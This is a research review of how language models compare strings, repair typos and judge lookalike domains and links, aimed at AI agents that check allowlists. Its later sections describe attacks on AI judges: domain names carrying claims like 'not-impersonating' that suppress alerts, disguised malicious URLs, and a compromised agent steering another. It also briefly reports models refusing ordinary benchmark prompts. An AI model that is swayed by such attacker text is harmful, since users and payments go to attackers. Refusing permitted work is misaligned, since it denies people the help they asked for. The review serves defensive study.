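Much of the evidence on how well models handle characters comes from counting questions, such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". Poor scores on these questions are weak evidence that a model will confuse two domains, because it can compare strings without counting letters. A model that counts every letter correctly can still miss that two letters have been swapped.

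CharBench is more relevant because it includes questions about position as well as counting. Uzan and Pinter took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a general text collection and told seven models to reply with only a number, so the models could not write out reasoning. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models and Mistral-7B.

| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
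|---|---|---|
| How many times does this character occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different characters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does this character first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does this character last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Uzan and Pinter then checked whether tokenization explained the errors. In the first counting task, GPT-4o's accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.01). Accuracy tended to fall as the number of occurrences to count rose (a correlation of −0.34).

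Tokenization mattered more when the model had to find a character's position. GPT-4o was less accurate when the character was inside a long token, with a correlation of −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. Of the six properties Uzan and Pinter examined, token length had the strongest correlation with GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions. This is relevant to typosquatting because a familiar brand name is likely to be one long token, and swapping two of its letters changes only their positions. Still, a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether the model was right.

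### Tests that involve finding a difference

One task in SubTokenTest closely resembles a real security check. Some software can draw the fingerprint of a cryptographic key as a small picture made of text characters, so people can compare two keys by eye. Hou and colleagues gave models two such pictures and asked them to list every position where the characters differed. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every difference and reports no false ones.

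| Model | F1 | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.07 | 1,331 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 0.58 | 2,744 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 0.95 | 7,237 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 | 12,665 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 6,624 |

The two results for o4-mini are the most informative because they come from the same model with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways, so comparing them is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning alone. To compare two fingerprints well, o4-mini generated more than 7,000 tokens, while a program can do it almost instantly. An LLM judge that has to approve hundreds of actions quickly may not have time for that.

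Two small Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both scored 0.00 even though they were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When Hou and colleagues forced the 7-billion-parameter model to reason for a set number of tokens on a task with biological sequences, its results peaked at around 2,000 tokens and got worse with longer reasoning.

The fingerprint task is harder than an exact identity check in one respect, because the model has to say where the differences are. GPT-4 might have recognised that two pictures were different without locating the changes, so the F1 score can't be converted into a rate of false accepts.

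*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, using 35,927 questions. One task presents two shuffled lists of up to 254 words or characters and asks which item differs. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 55.9%, compared with 92.9% for people. Claude Opus 4 scored 30.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 16.0%. The length and shuffling of the lists make this task considerably harder than comparing two domain names. It is more like checking whether somebody has altered an entry in a long allowlist.

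Another TASE task replaces characters with visually similar ones and asks the model to restore the original text. The best model, again o3, scored 48.9%, compared with 85.9% for people. A higher score would not necessarily mean better security, because the task requires recovering the original text despite the altered characters, while an identity check must reject a name that contains them.

When Zhao and colleagues told models to think step by step, average accuracy across the benchmark rose from 24.6% to 37.3% for o1-mini and from 12.8% to 18.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but barely changed for ByteDance's Doubao Lite. This is consistent with SubTokenTest, where extra reasoning helped only models that were already capable enough to use it.

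None of these tests requires a model to say whether two short identifiers are the same. There doesn't seem to be a published test that does this with current frontier models, using a mixture of identical pairs and pairs that differ by one character. The newest model in the results above is GPT-5, from August 2025, and models have improved considerably since then. *SyntaxBench* (2026) includes the closely related task of finding the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, where zero would mean that the strings are identical. It also includes the task of deciding whether a string is a palindrome, which amounts to comparing the string with its reverse.

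### Finding an identifier in a list

An allowlist usually has more than one entry, so the model has to compare the presented name with each of them. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested a very simple version of this task, asking, for example, whether the set of Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs and Spades contains "North". The researchers used 22 sets and wrote many variations of the question in English and Python. They limited each set to four elements because errors had increased with set size in preliminary experiments. Company allowlists can have hundreds of entries, but the wrong answers in this test were ordinary words, not near copies of the right ones.

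Psychologists test a similar ability in people by showing them a list of words and later asking whether a given word was on it. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to language models. In one experiment, a model wrongly recognised 5.3% of the words that had not been on the list. The rate rose to 11.4% for words chosen because they were related in meaning to words on the list. Performance also declined as lists grew longer. The same error in an allowlist check would accept a name that isn't on the list, although a typosquatter's name resembles the original in spelling rather than meaning.

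*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested a model on near-identical entries by having it retrieve a numeric code from a text with 50 distracting sentences. The model was right every time when none of them closely imitated the sentence with the correct code. Accuracy fell to 67% with one close imitation, 33% with two and zero when all 50 were imitations.

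These figures may not show a failure to compare strings. The imitations had the same wording as the correct sentence and differed only in the number. Unless something else in the text identified the right code, a model could only guess, and guessing would give 50% accuracy with one imitation and 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials. In the same study, decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that clear labels for approved accounts may help an agent, provided that an attacker can't write text with the same label.

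### Copying long identifiers

Agents often have to copy an identifier, for example from an invoice into a payment form, and a single wrong character makes the copy wrong. In SubTokenTest's cipher tasks, GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, on a scale where 1 is identical, but only 40% were exactly right. Those tasks involved transforming text as well as reproducing it, so plain copying should be easier.

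Small per-character error rates also add up over long strings. If a model copied each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would copy about 96% of 42-character Ethereum addresses without a mistake, but only about 5% of 3,000-character strings.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested models on strings of zeros and ones, from 128 to about 4,000 characters long. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer. Accuracy also fell when the strings contained more repeated passages, perhaps because a model that uses the last few characters to find its place then has several possible matches. Most security identifiers are easier than these strings. A SHA-256 hash, a common file fingerprint, has 64 hexadecimal characters. Such hashes and Ethereum addresses are shorter than any string in the test and contain few long repeats.

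*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tests more relevant lengths, starting with random strings of 30 and 100 lowercase letters, and requires an exact match. However, it uses only 50 trials for each length and type of string. A model that copied all 50 correctly could still plausibly have a true failure rate of almost 6%, which would be far too high for payments. A test of this size can therefore reveal a serious weakness but can't establish that copying is safe. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with similar confidence would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

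### What changes when the model can run code

Code can compare two strings perfectly, and early research found that models do better at string tasks when they write programs. *StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,511 kinds of string operation, such as finding the first "dc" in a hash. On hashes, GPT-4o was right 48.9% of the time with plain instructions, 52.0% when told to reason step by step, and 68.0% when prompted to answer with a program. People working by hand scored 95.7% on the same material. The GPT-4o scores are now dated, but the advantage of code over step-by-step reasoning is still informative.

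A check written in code can still give the wrong answer if the model copies one of the strings incorrectly. Suppose an agent reads a link to `exampel.com` in an email and writes a line of code to compare it with `example.com`. If the agent types `example.com` on both sides, perhaps because it has silently corrected the spelling, the code will report a match. To avoid this, the surrounding software can extract the link from the email and pass it directly to the check, so that the model never retypes it.

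## Why might a model treat a misspelled name as the original?

A language model is usually right to read "exampel" as "example". A model learns by predicting how text continues, and a typo rarely changes what the writer says next, so the model predicts better if it responds to the word the writer meant. Later training for helpfulness probably strengthens the habit, because a user who mistypes a question still wants an answer. The result is semantic generalization, which means responding to a text's meaning rather than its exact characters, so different spellings lead to the same response.

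Tolerating misspellings is often an advantage over ordinary code. *GLARE* (2026), which describes an interface for asking plain-language questions about a machine-learning system, compares a language model with regex patterns on questions containing spelling errors. The model matched the intended query 79.6% of the time and the patterns only 48.7%, because a pattern needs the exact word. An exact identity check, however, should be as strict as the patterns and reject a misspelled name.

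A model may need to correct one apparent typo and preserve another in the same message. If a user writes "opne exampel.com", the model should read "opne" as "open" but leave "exampel.com" unchanged. Both look like misspelled English words, and only the context shows that the second is an identifier.

### How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces

Researchers have traced part of this ability to detokenization, a process in which a model combines the tokens of a word into something close to its representation of the whole word. Suppose a tokenizer splits `exampel` into `exam` and `pel`. The proposed process would then work like this:

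1. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
2. In the first few layers, attention carries information about `exam` to the position of `pel`.
3. Feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, turn this mixture into a vector close to the one for `example`. Later layers work largely with the result.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this on several models, including Meta's Llama 2 7B. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, then checked at each layer which vocabulary entry was nearest to the vector at the word's last token. Around layer 15, the nearest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. They repeated the test on words with two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter missing or a letter added. The nearest entry was the correct spelling for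 about 40% of these misspelled words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer.

Kaplan and colleagues also removed the feed-forward outputs that carried the whole word. This cut the match rate for split words from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. When the split word was a country's name, the model's accuracy at giving the capital fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% after random removals. The rebuilt word therefore influences the model's answers, but these tests used correctly spelled words, so they don't show that it has the same influence when the input has a typo.

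In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) later found where this combining happens by copying activations from one split word to another. In one case, moving a single attention output from `po` + `or` into `err` + `or` led the model to build "poor" instead of "error". In all twelve models they tested, the combining happened in the early layers, through attention followed by feed-forward networks. Their method works only for words that the tokenizer can also represent as one token, which excludes many proper names and technical terms. Kaplan and colleagues did test words that always take several tokens, and Llama 2 could repeat 77% of them from a single internal vector. So a model probably has a stored form of a famous brand name for a misspelling to resemble, but it may not have one for an obscure package.

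A model's ability to repair a misspelled word doesn't seem to depend much on the surrounding sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words ("relationship" became "relatinioshp") and compared each model's vectors for the original and scrambled versions. In three Llama models, the vectors for lightly scrambled words almost matched the originals by the final layer, while those for fully scrambled words reached a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, so a model might also repair a misspelled name that appears on its own in an approval request.

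Developers probably can't turn off typo repair without making the model worse at other tasks. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos and turned them off. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, accuracy at naming a word from its definition then fell from 86% to 73% for definitions with one typo and from 100% to 84% for definitions without typos, so the same neurons also help the model process correctly spelled text.

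### Reading through heavy noise

Models can recover meaning from text far more corrupted than a lookalike domain. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. They inserted one, two or three random invisible Unicode characters after every visible character, so that a person sees an ordinary question but the model receives single letters separated by noise. The table gives the share of school-level maths problems that each model solved.

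| Model | No noise | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The models did not always write out the clean text first. With one invisible character per letter and its thinking mode off, Qwen3-30B wrote an accurate clean version in 22% of its answers, a flawed version in 45% and none in 33%. Llama 3.1 70B attempted one in only 5%. An accurate clean version helped. Qwen solved 93% of the problems when it wrote one, compared with 28% when its version had errors and 33% when it wrote none. Telling Qwen to remove the noise first raised its overall accuracy from 43% to 66%.

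Even when Qwen did rewrite a problem, it produced whole words or parts of words instead of copying letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer from this that the model had recovered the meaning before it began to write. Answers without a clean version of the problem are more worrying for someone auditing an agent, because they leave no record of how the model read the text.

The study is limited as evidence about lookalike names. It covers only inserted characters, not swaps, deletions or substitutions. It also scores problem-solving, and a maths problem contains many clues to a garbled word that a domain name lacks.

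Ordinary typos still lower the accuracy of recent models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four sets of reasoning questions with a tenth of the words misspelled. Swapping neighbouring letters, as in exampel.com, reduced GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 85.8%. With extended reasoning, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 81.8%. If the model had read every misspelled word exactly as the original, its accuracy would not have changed. Reading more typos as the intended words would raise these scores, but it would not by itself make the model better at rejecting a lookalike name.

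### Three failures that look alike

Suppose an agent may open only example.com, receives a link to exampel.com and approves it. At least three failures could lie behind the approval:

- **Missed difference:** the model treats the two names as the same, and the changed letters play no part in its decision.
- **Excused typo:** the model registers the change but concludes that the sender meant example.com.
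- **Silent correction:** the model writes example.com where its input has exampel.com, and later steps use the corrected name.

A model might accept a misspelled name because it missed the difference, or because it saw the difference and excused it as a typo. Telling the model to refuse any misspelled name could stop it from excusing typos, but wouldn't help if it hadn't noticed the misspelling.

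In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, multiple-choice law questions full of typos and asked for only the answer. Several replies began with "Likely a typo..." and then gave an answer. Excusing typos was sensible for a law question, but doing the same with a domain name would help an attacker, who picks a misspelling because it looks like an accident.

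A verdict alone doesn't show which failure occurred. Chiba and colleagues built their test domains from a misspelled brand followed by `-developer-test`, which can suggest a legitimate test service. A model that accepts such a name may have missed the misspelling, or noticed it and taken it to be part of a developer's test. If the prompt left out the official domain, the model may also have misremembered it. Wrong answers about spelling are similarly ambiguous. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding an extra R to "strawberry", along with a distracting parenthesis, made Gemini answer incorrectly in November 2025. The error alone can't show whether Gemini missed the extra letter or treated it as a typo.

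Silent correction is the best-documented reason, and most of the evidence comes from models that transcribe images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters in page images and gave the pages to 15 systems. On scrambled English words, 59% of the errors made by olmOCR-2-7B restored the original spelling, as did 27% of those made by Qwen3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash and traditional character-recognition software made no such errors. Models that correct spelling can do so inconsistently. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, a Qwen model corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes".

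The harm from a silent correction depends on which address the agent or user then opens. If the agent opens the corrected address, it reaches the real example.com and the attack fails. If it only tells the user that the link leads to example.com, the user may click the original link and reach the attacker. Correction is also harmful when the odd spelling is right: if a supplier owns exampel.com, a payment or confidential file meant for it could go to whoever owns example.com.

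### What evidence would separate them?

One way to test whether a model misread its input or overrode it is to keep the input fixed and change the question. *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) did this with images of false handwritten equations such as 37 × 9 = 533. Vision models sometimes transcribed the result as 333, the correct product, even though they read the 5 correctly when asked for that digit alone. This suggests that the models replaced the 5 to make the equation correct, rather than misreading it.

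Some corrections could still be chance misreadings, so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimated how many each model's ordinary digit errors would produce. On 300 new pairs of true and false equations, nine of ten open models made about 7 to 20 times as many corrections as estimated. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with an estimated 1.6. When the researchers supplied the equations as typed text, the open models corrected at most 0.7% of them. This result is more relevant to an agent that receives links as text, and it is fairly reassuring, although 0.7% would be a high error rate for payments and the test covered arithmetic, not spelling.

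A similar experiment with domain names could put three questions to the model in separate conversations, so that a question about spelling doesn't influence the decision. The likely results would be:

| Failure | Are the names identical? | Copy the link | Why open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed difference | "Yes" | May be correct | Treats the link as the approved site |
| Excused typo | "No" | Correct | Cites a typo or harmless variant |
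| Silent correction | May be "no" | `example.com` | Cites `example.com` |

The experiment would also need matching pairs, since a model that always answered "no" would otherwise get a perfect score. The model should also have to identify where the names differ. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025), a small Qwen model scored 58.5 out of 100 at detecting whether an image contained a spelling error but only 8.3 at locating it.

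The reasons in the last column are weaker evidence than the other answers. A stated reason can show that the model detected the misspelling but dismissed it as a typo. However, a model may use information that it never writes down, so a reason that doesn't mention the misspelling doesn't prove that the model failed to detect it.

### Does the rebuilding cause false accepts?

There seems to be no published evidence that models treat a misspelled name as the original. The mechanism makes false accepts plausible, but a model that recognizes the intended name despite a misspelling may still be able to report the misspelling.

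A model can access the information it needs to tell a misspelled name from the original. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that, in later layers, models lose information about the individual tokens in multi-token words. However, when a model generates its answer, its early layers can still attend to those tokens as they were before that loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to tell real words from made-up ones with 89% accuracy. Their made-up words were shuffled tokens, though, so a near copy of a brand name would presumably be harder to detect.

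Older models read well but spelled poorly. In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words* (Shin and Kaneko, 2024), GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 for replacing words in a text but only 0.56 for replacing letters. Newer models can read and spell well. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues disguised competition maths problems, for example by reversing the letters of every word or interleaving the letters of two problems, and explained the rule to the models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, although Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. These models had instructions to decode the letters, but an agent opening a link usually has no such instructions.

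Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer as it transcribed images. The model wrongly restored an altered word's original spelling only when its final-layer representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. It made this error for up to 10% of words with four to six letters and for none with more than seven. This is the closest evidence for a link between representations and specific errors, but it is a correlation in one small model on a transcription task.

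Zhu and colleagues replaced the vectors of misspelled tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with those of nearby correct ones. This raised accuracy on 100 maths problems from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. The result is causal evidence that the representation of a misspelling affects the answer, but the experiment tested maths problems, not decisions to approve a name.

A direct test would start with lookalike names that a model wrongly approves. Researchers would make the model's internal representation of each lookalike less similar to that of the original, then check whether approvals fell more than after random changes of the same size. They would also need to check that the model still accepted the genuine names, because a badly damaged model might refuse everything. Until someone runs such a test, other explanations remain possible. The model could represent the difference clearly but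 give it too little weight, or it could interpret its instructions as allowing any site that seems related to the approved one.

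## How accurately do models judge domain names and links?

Language models flag most lookalike domains in published tests, but their error rates depend heavily on the prompt and on the other words in the name. One model flagged every imitation in a test of 64 brands, then missed more than half after the researchers added phrases such as "not-impersonating" to the names. In most of these tests, the model judges whether a name or link looks dangerous, not whether it exactly matches the approved one. The results are therefore indirect evidence about exact identity checks, and some reflect how cautious a model is more than how well it compares names.

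### Safety claims inside a domain name

Whoever registers a domain chooses the words in it, and those words can include a claim that the domain is safe. Chiba and colleagues designed *ClaimMirage* to measure how such claims change a model's verdict. They chose 64 brands, mostly technology and software services, and gave each one a fixed misspelling. For the fictional ExampleCorp, which owns `example.com`, the basic imitation would be `exampel-developer-test.com`. They then added a claim in one of two places:

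- inside the registrable domain, as in `exampel-developer-test-not-phishing.com`, which the attacker has to register as a new name
- in a subdomain, as in `not-phishing.exampel-developer-test.com`, which costs the owner of the basic imitation nothing

Five of the claims deny a risk, and five are endorsements such as "official" and "verified". Any added word makes a name longer and changes how it looks, so each claim has a control word with the same number of characters and hyphens, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing" and "optional" for "official". If the model raises fewer alerts for "not-phishing" than for "not-archived", length cannot be the reason.

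The researchers tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They wrote 18 versions of the prompt by combining three wordings of the task, three amounts of reference information (the brand with its official domain, the brand alone, or nothing) and two ways of presenting the name. Each model judged 54 names for each of 64 brands under every version of the prompt, in two rounds, for a total of 622,080 judgments.

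The main measure is the alert-rate gap. For each brand, a model judges ten names with claims (five words in two rounds) and ten with controls. If *a* is the share of those ten judgments that raise an alert, then

gap = (100 / 64) × Σ [*a*(control) − *a*(claim)],

where the sum runs over the 64 brands and the result is in percentage points. A brand for which the model flags nine of the ten control names and four of the ten claim names contributes 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the sum. A positive gap means that the claims suppressed alerts.

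The effect can be large, as it was for Llama 3.3 70B. With the official domain in the prompt, the model flagged every basic imitation and no official domain. Adding control words inside the registrable domain lowered its alert rate to 90.2% (577 of 640 judgments). Adding denials of risk instead lowered it to 44.8% (287 of 640), a gap of 290 judgments, or 45.3 percentage points. The gap was similar, at 41.6 points, when the words were in a subdomain rather than the registrable domain.

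The average conceals large differences between the five denials:

| Claim | Control | Gap (points) | Brands where only the claim avoided an alert, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-impersonating | not-preconfigured | 92.2 | 59 of 64 |
| not-suspicious | not-configured | 66.4 | 37 of 64 |
| not-typosquatting | not-reconstructed | 28.1 | 13 of 64 |
| not-malware | not-updated | 23.4 | 13 of 64 |
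| not-phishing | not-archived | 16.4 | 8 of 64 |

It isn't clear why "not-impersonating" works so much better than "not-phishing". The prompt told Llama to look for both impersonation and phishing, so repeating a word from the instructions doesn't explain the difference.

Llama flagged all the misspelled names before the researchers added anything to them, so it probably wasn't reading `exampel` as `example`. It seems to have treated the attacker's own text as evidence of safety, which means a model that can detect a misspelling may still not act on it.

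Endorsements didn't mislead Llama in the same way. They changed its alert rate by only about one percentage point when the prompt included the official domain, but raised it from 32.3% for the controls to 98.0% when the prompt gave no reference.

### The same model under different prompts

When the prompt included the official domain, the denials had little effect on some models. Gemma 3 27B's gaps ranged from 0 to 1.4 points across all versions of that prompt, and gpt-oss-20b's ranged from 0.8 to 5.6. In the setup where Llama failed badly, Gemma 3 27B flagged every name with a denial and every matching control, and raised no false alerts on official domains. Gemma has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

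Without the reference, Gemma 3 27B did considerably worse, flagging 88.1% of the control names and 55.5% of those with denials. Chiba and colleagues also asked each model to name the brands' official domains from memory, and the models gave the expected answer for 54 to 61 of the 64. A model working from memory would therefore lack the right name to compare against for 3 to 10 of these brands, even though they are well-known technology brands. The problem is probably worse for small suppliers that rarely appear in training data.

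Small changes in wording also affected the gap. When the prompt named the brand but not its domain, Llama's gap was 23.3 points if the prompt told the model to act as a security classifier, 50.9 if it asked for a risk assessment and 64.5 if it asked for a decision about threats. A developer would have no obvious reason to expect one of these wordings to leave the model nearly three times as vulnerable as another.

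Splitting the name into labelled parts shows the model which text is only a subdomain, but this may help one model and make another worse. For Llama with the official domain, it eliminated the subdomain gap and reduced the gap for claims inside the registrable domain from 45.3 to 19.8 points. For Gemma 3 12B, it increased the second gap from 23.8 to 51.9 points.

False rejects also varied by model and prompt. Given raw names, Gemma 3 4B flagged between 16.4% and 78.1% of the official domains, depending on the prompt. The three other Llama and Gemma models flagged none of them, and gpt-oss-20b flagged at most 1.6%. Splitting the names into parts raised Gemma 3 4B's range to between 75.8% and 100%.

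The models also sometimes gave different answers when the researchers repeated an identical request. Between 0.4% and 6.1% of answers changed, depending on the model, even though the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. Each model judged 62,208 names twice, so even the most consistent one changed its answer for about 250 names.

### What comparing registrable domains would answer

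Ordinary code that compared each name's registrable domain with the official one would make no errors here. For each brand, it would accept the official domain and reject the other 53 names. Words such as "not-impersonating" would not affect the result, because the registrable domain would still be wrong whether or not they changed it.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Chiba and colleagues asked them whether a name was likely to be deceptive or malicious, not whether two domains were equal. Llama might have answered the equality question correctly for the same names it let through.

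An exact-match check can't replace a threat assessment in every setting. A company's network log contains thousands of domains that belong to other organisations, and a program that raised an alert for anything other than `example.com` would flag almost all of them. But when the rule is "open only `example.com`", a program only needs to check whether the domains match. Asking a model to assess the threat instead gives an attacker a chance to influence a decision that requires no judgment.

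The results are also limited because all the imitations followed one naming pattern and ended in `.com`, and the official domains were a narrow sample of genuine names. The five models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

### Malicious links with no approved list

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported far higher failure rates in *MalURLBench*, a set of 61,845 disguised links to malicious websites. They took domains from public blocklists, left the registrable domain unchanged, and put misleading text in the parts of the address that a site's owner can write freely, as in `https://bad-site.test/?this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service`. Other links contained a famous domain, such as `www.google.com`, in front of the malicious one.

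Each link appeared in a short message for one of ten everyday scenarios, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather. An agent then rated the risk, following an odd instruction to combine a model of personality with the Reid Technique, a method of police interrogation. Across 12 models, the average success rate of the attacks ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% for Mixtral 8x7B.

Disguising a malicious link seems to help it get accepted. In a small trial on Llama 3 8B, with 20 attempts per link, the model accepted two undisguised malicious links 15% and 20% of the time, and two disguised ones 60% and 75% of the time. Links worded to sound useful or popular succeeded more often (71.5%) than those that imitated a known website (60.9%). The imitations test exact identity checking more closely, because they contain an approved-looking name in the wrong position.

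Success rates also varied by scenario. Averaged across the models, they ranged from about 55% for shopping links to more than 80% for weather links. GPT-4o accepted 13% of the food delivery links but 77% of the weather links. Kong and colleagues suggest that models are more careful when a task involves money or personal information. However, the risk doesn't come only from the stated task, since a malicious site can attack someone checking the weather as easily as someone shopping.

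These figures probably overstate how often a current model would accept a typical malicious link, partly because the tested models are old. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and the newest is a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 from September 2025.

The researchers also selected the attacks for success. If a set of links fooled a model no more than 10% of the time in one scenario, an algorithm rewrote them for up to ten rounds, using the successful links as examples. This raised GPT-4o's failure rate on parcel links from 1% to 31%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's published scores before this step average about 14%, less than half the headline 32.9%. Real attackers can refine their links too, so the higher figure is relevant to determined attacks. But the algorithm rewrote links only where a model had resisted well, which narrows the measured gap between stronger and weaker models.

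The most important limit for exact identity checks is that the prompts contained no approved domain to compare the link against. The parcel message described the link as "the official tracking page", and the model had to decide whether an unfamiliar domain was trustworthy without any information about its reputation. An allowlist would refuse almost all of these links regardless of the added text. The exception is hacked legitimate websites, because a company might have approved one of those domains before the attack.

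Kong and colleagues also built a filter called URLGuard by training Llama 2 7B on 280 labelled links, half of them malicious. The original model had accepted nearly everything. URLGuard reduced the attacks' success rate to 14% or less in seven of the nine test scenarios, but it still accepted 61% of the malicious music links and 70% of the malicious weather links. The researchers don't report how many genuine links it rejected. A filter that refused every link would reduce the attacks' success rate to zero, so these results don't show whether URLGuard would be usable.

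### Misspellings that fared no better than an unrelated name

An earlier study by an overlapping team did include misspelled domains. Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one compromised agent recommend a link and another agent assess its risk. They tried 11 disguises, ten times each. In one setup with GPT-4o-mini and no added defence, the results included:

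| Disguise | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Added letter | `googlee.com` | 9 of 10 |
| Replaced letter | `goegle.com` | 8 of 10 |
| Cyrillic letter | `google.com` with a Cyrillic "o" | 4 of 10 |
| Real name as a subdomain | `google.com.` in front of the attacker's domain | 0 of 10 |
| None | An unrelated domain owned by the attacker | 8 of 10 |

The last row shows that GPT-4o-mini accepted an unrelated domain as often as `goegle.com`, so the misspelling gave the attacker little or no advantage. The model may have distinguished `goegle.com` from Google's domain and accepted it anyway, because its instructions didn't limit it to Google. A high acceptance rate for misspelled names is evidence that the model confuses them with the real ones only if it accepts unrelated names less often.

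The results also varied with the software framework. With the same model and arrangement of agents, the domain with a Cyrillic letter succeeded in all ten attempts in one framework, four in another and none in a third. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates. Four successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

Added defences sometimes made attacks more successful. One lowered the average attack success rate across the 11 disguises from 50.9% to 47.2%, but two others raised it to more than 80%. Removing the word "secure" from an attacker's message raised its success rate from 0% to 100%, perhaps because the word had prompted the model to reason about security. In another setup, averaged over all the defences, the attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 51.4% against DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27.3% against Qwen-Plus. Kong and colleagues'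 results are good evidence that models vary, but only weak evidence of how often any of them mistakes one name for another.

### Detectors built to find lookalike domains

Models do much better when the software around them supplies the domains that a name may be imitating and instructions on what to look for. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024) describes a detector that searches a list of 100,000 popular domains for the one most similar to each new name. It gives a language model these domains as references, along with the new names split into their parts.

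The system also tests the model as it works by inserting four names with known answers, such as `amazon.com` and `amzaon.com`, into each batch of 100. If the model gets one wrong, the system discards the results and tries again. It also checks that every domain in the answer was in the input and that the domain supposedly being imitated exists. These checks detect batches in which the model has plainly failed, but they can't prove that the other answers are correct.

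The researchers tested the detector on 1,649 malicious lookalikes of popular domains. The table shows the share that each model found alone and with the references and checks.

| Type of lookalike | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 in full system | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 77.8% | 98.1% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Visually similar characters | 57.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
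| Different ending, such as `.shop` for `.com` | 6.4% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 95.5% |
| Added words | 30.7% | 81.4% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| All types, including two others | 49.5% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |

Most of GPT-3.5's improvement came from the references, which alone raised its overall score to 84.2%. The stronger GPT-4o had less to gain, probably because it could already recognize most of the popular domains. But even in the full system, GPT-4o missed about 19 of the 369 misspelled names, which an allowlist would have refused.

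The scores that Chiba and colleagues call accuracy measure only the share of lookalikes the detector found, because the test set contains no genuine domains. A program that flagged everything would score 100%. In a month of live data, the system flagged 34,359 of about 2.1 million new names. The researchers looked for legitimate services behind the flagged names and found no clear evidence of any. This is somewhat reassuring about false alarms, though only 27.8% of these names had been flagged as malicious by at least one security scanner.

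Training a model specifically for the task also helps. Welch (2025, *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection*) trained several small models on about 2,300 examples, many generated by ChatGPT. On a separate set of just over 400 domains, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B improved from 91% to 98% accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 2% to 92%, but its initial score was low more because it often refused the task or ignored the required format than because it couldn't compare names.

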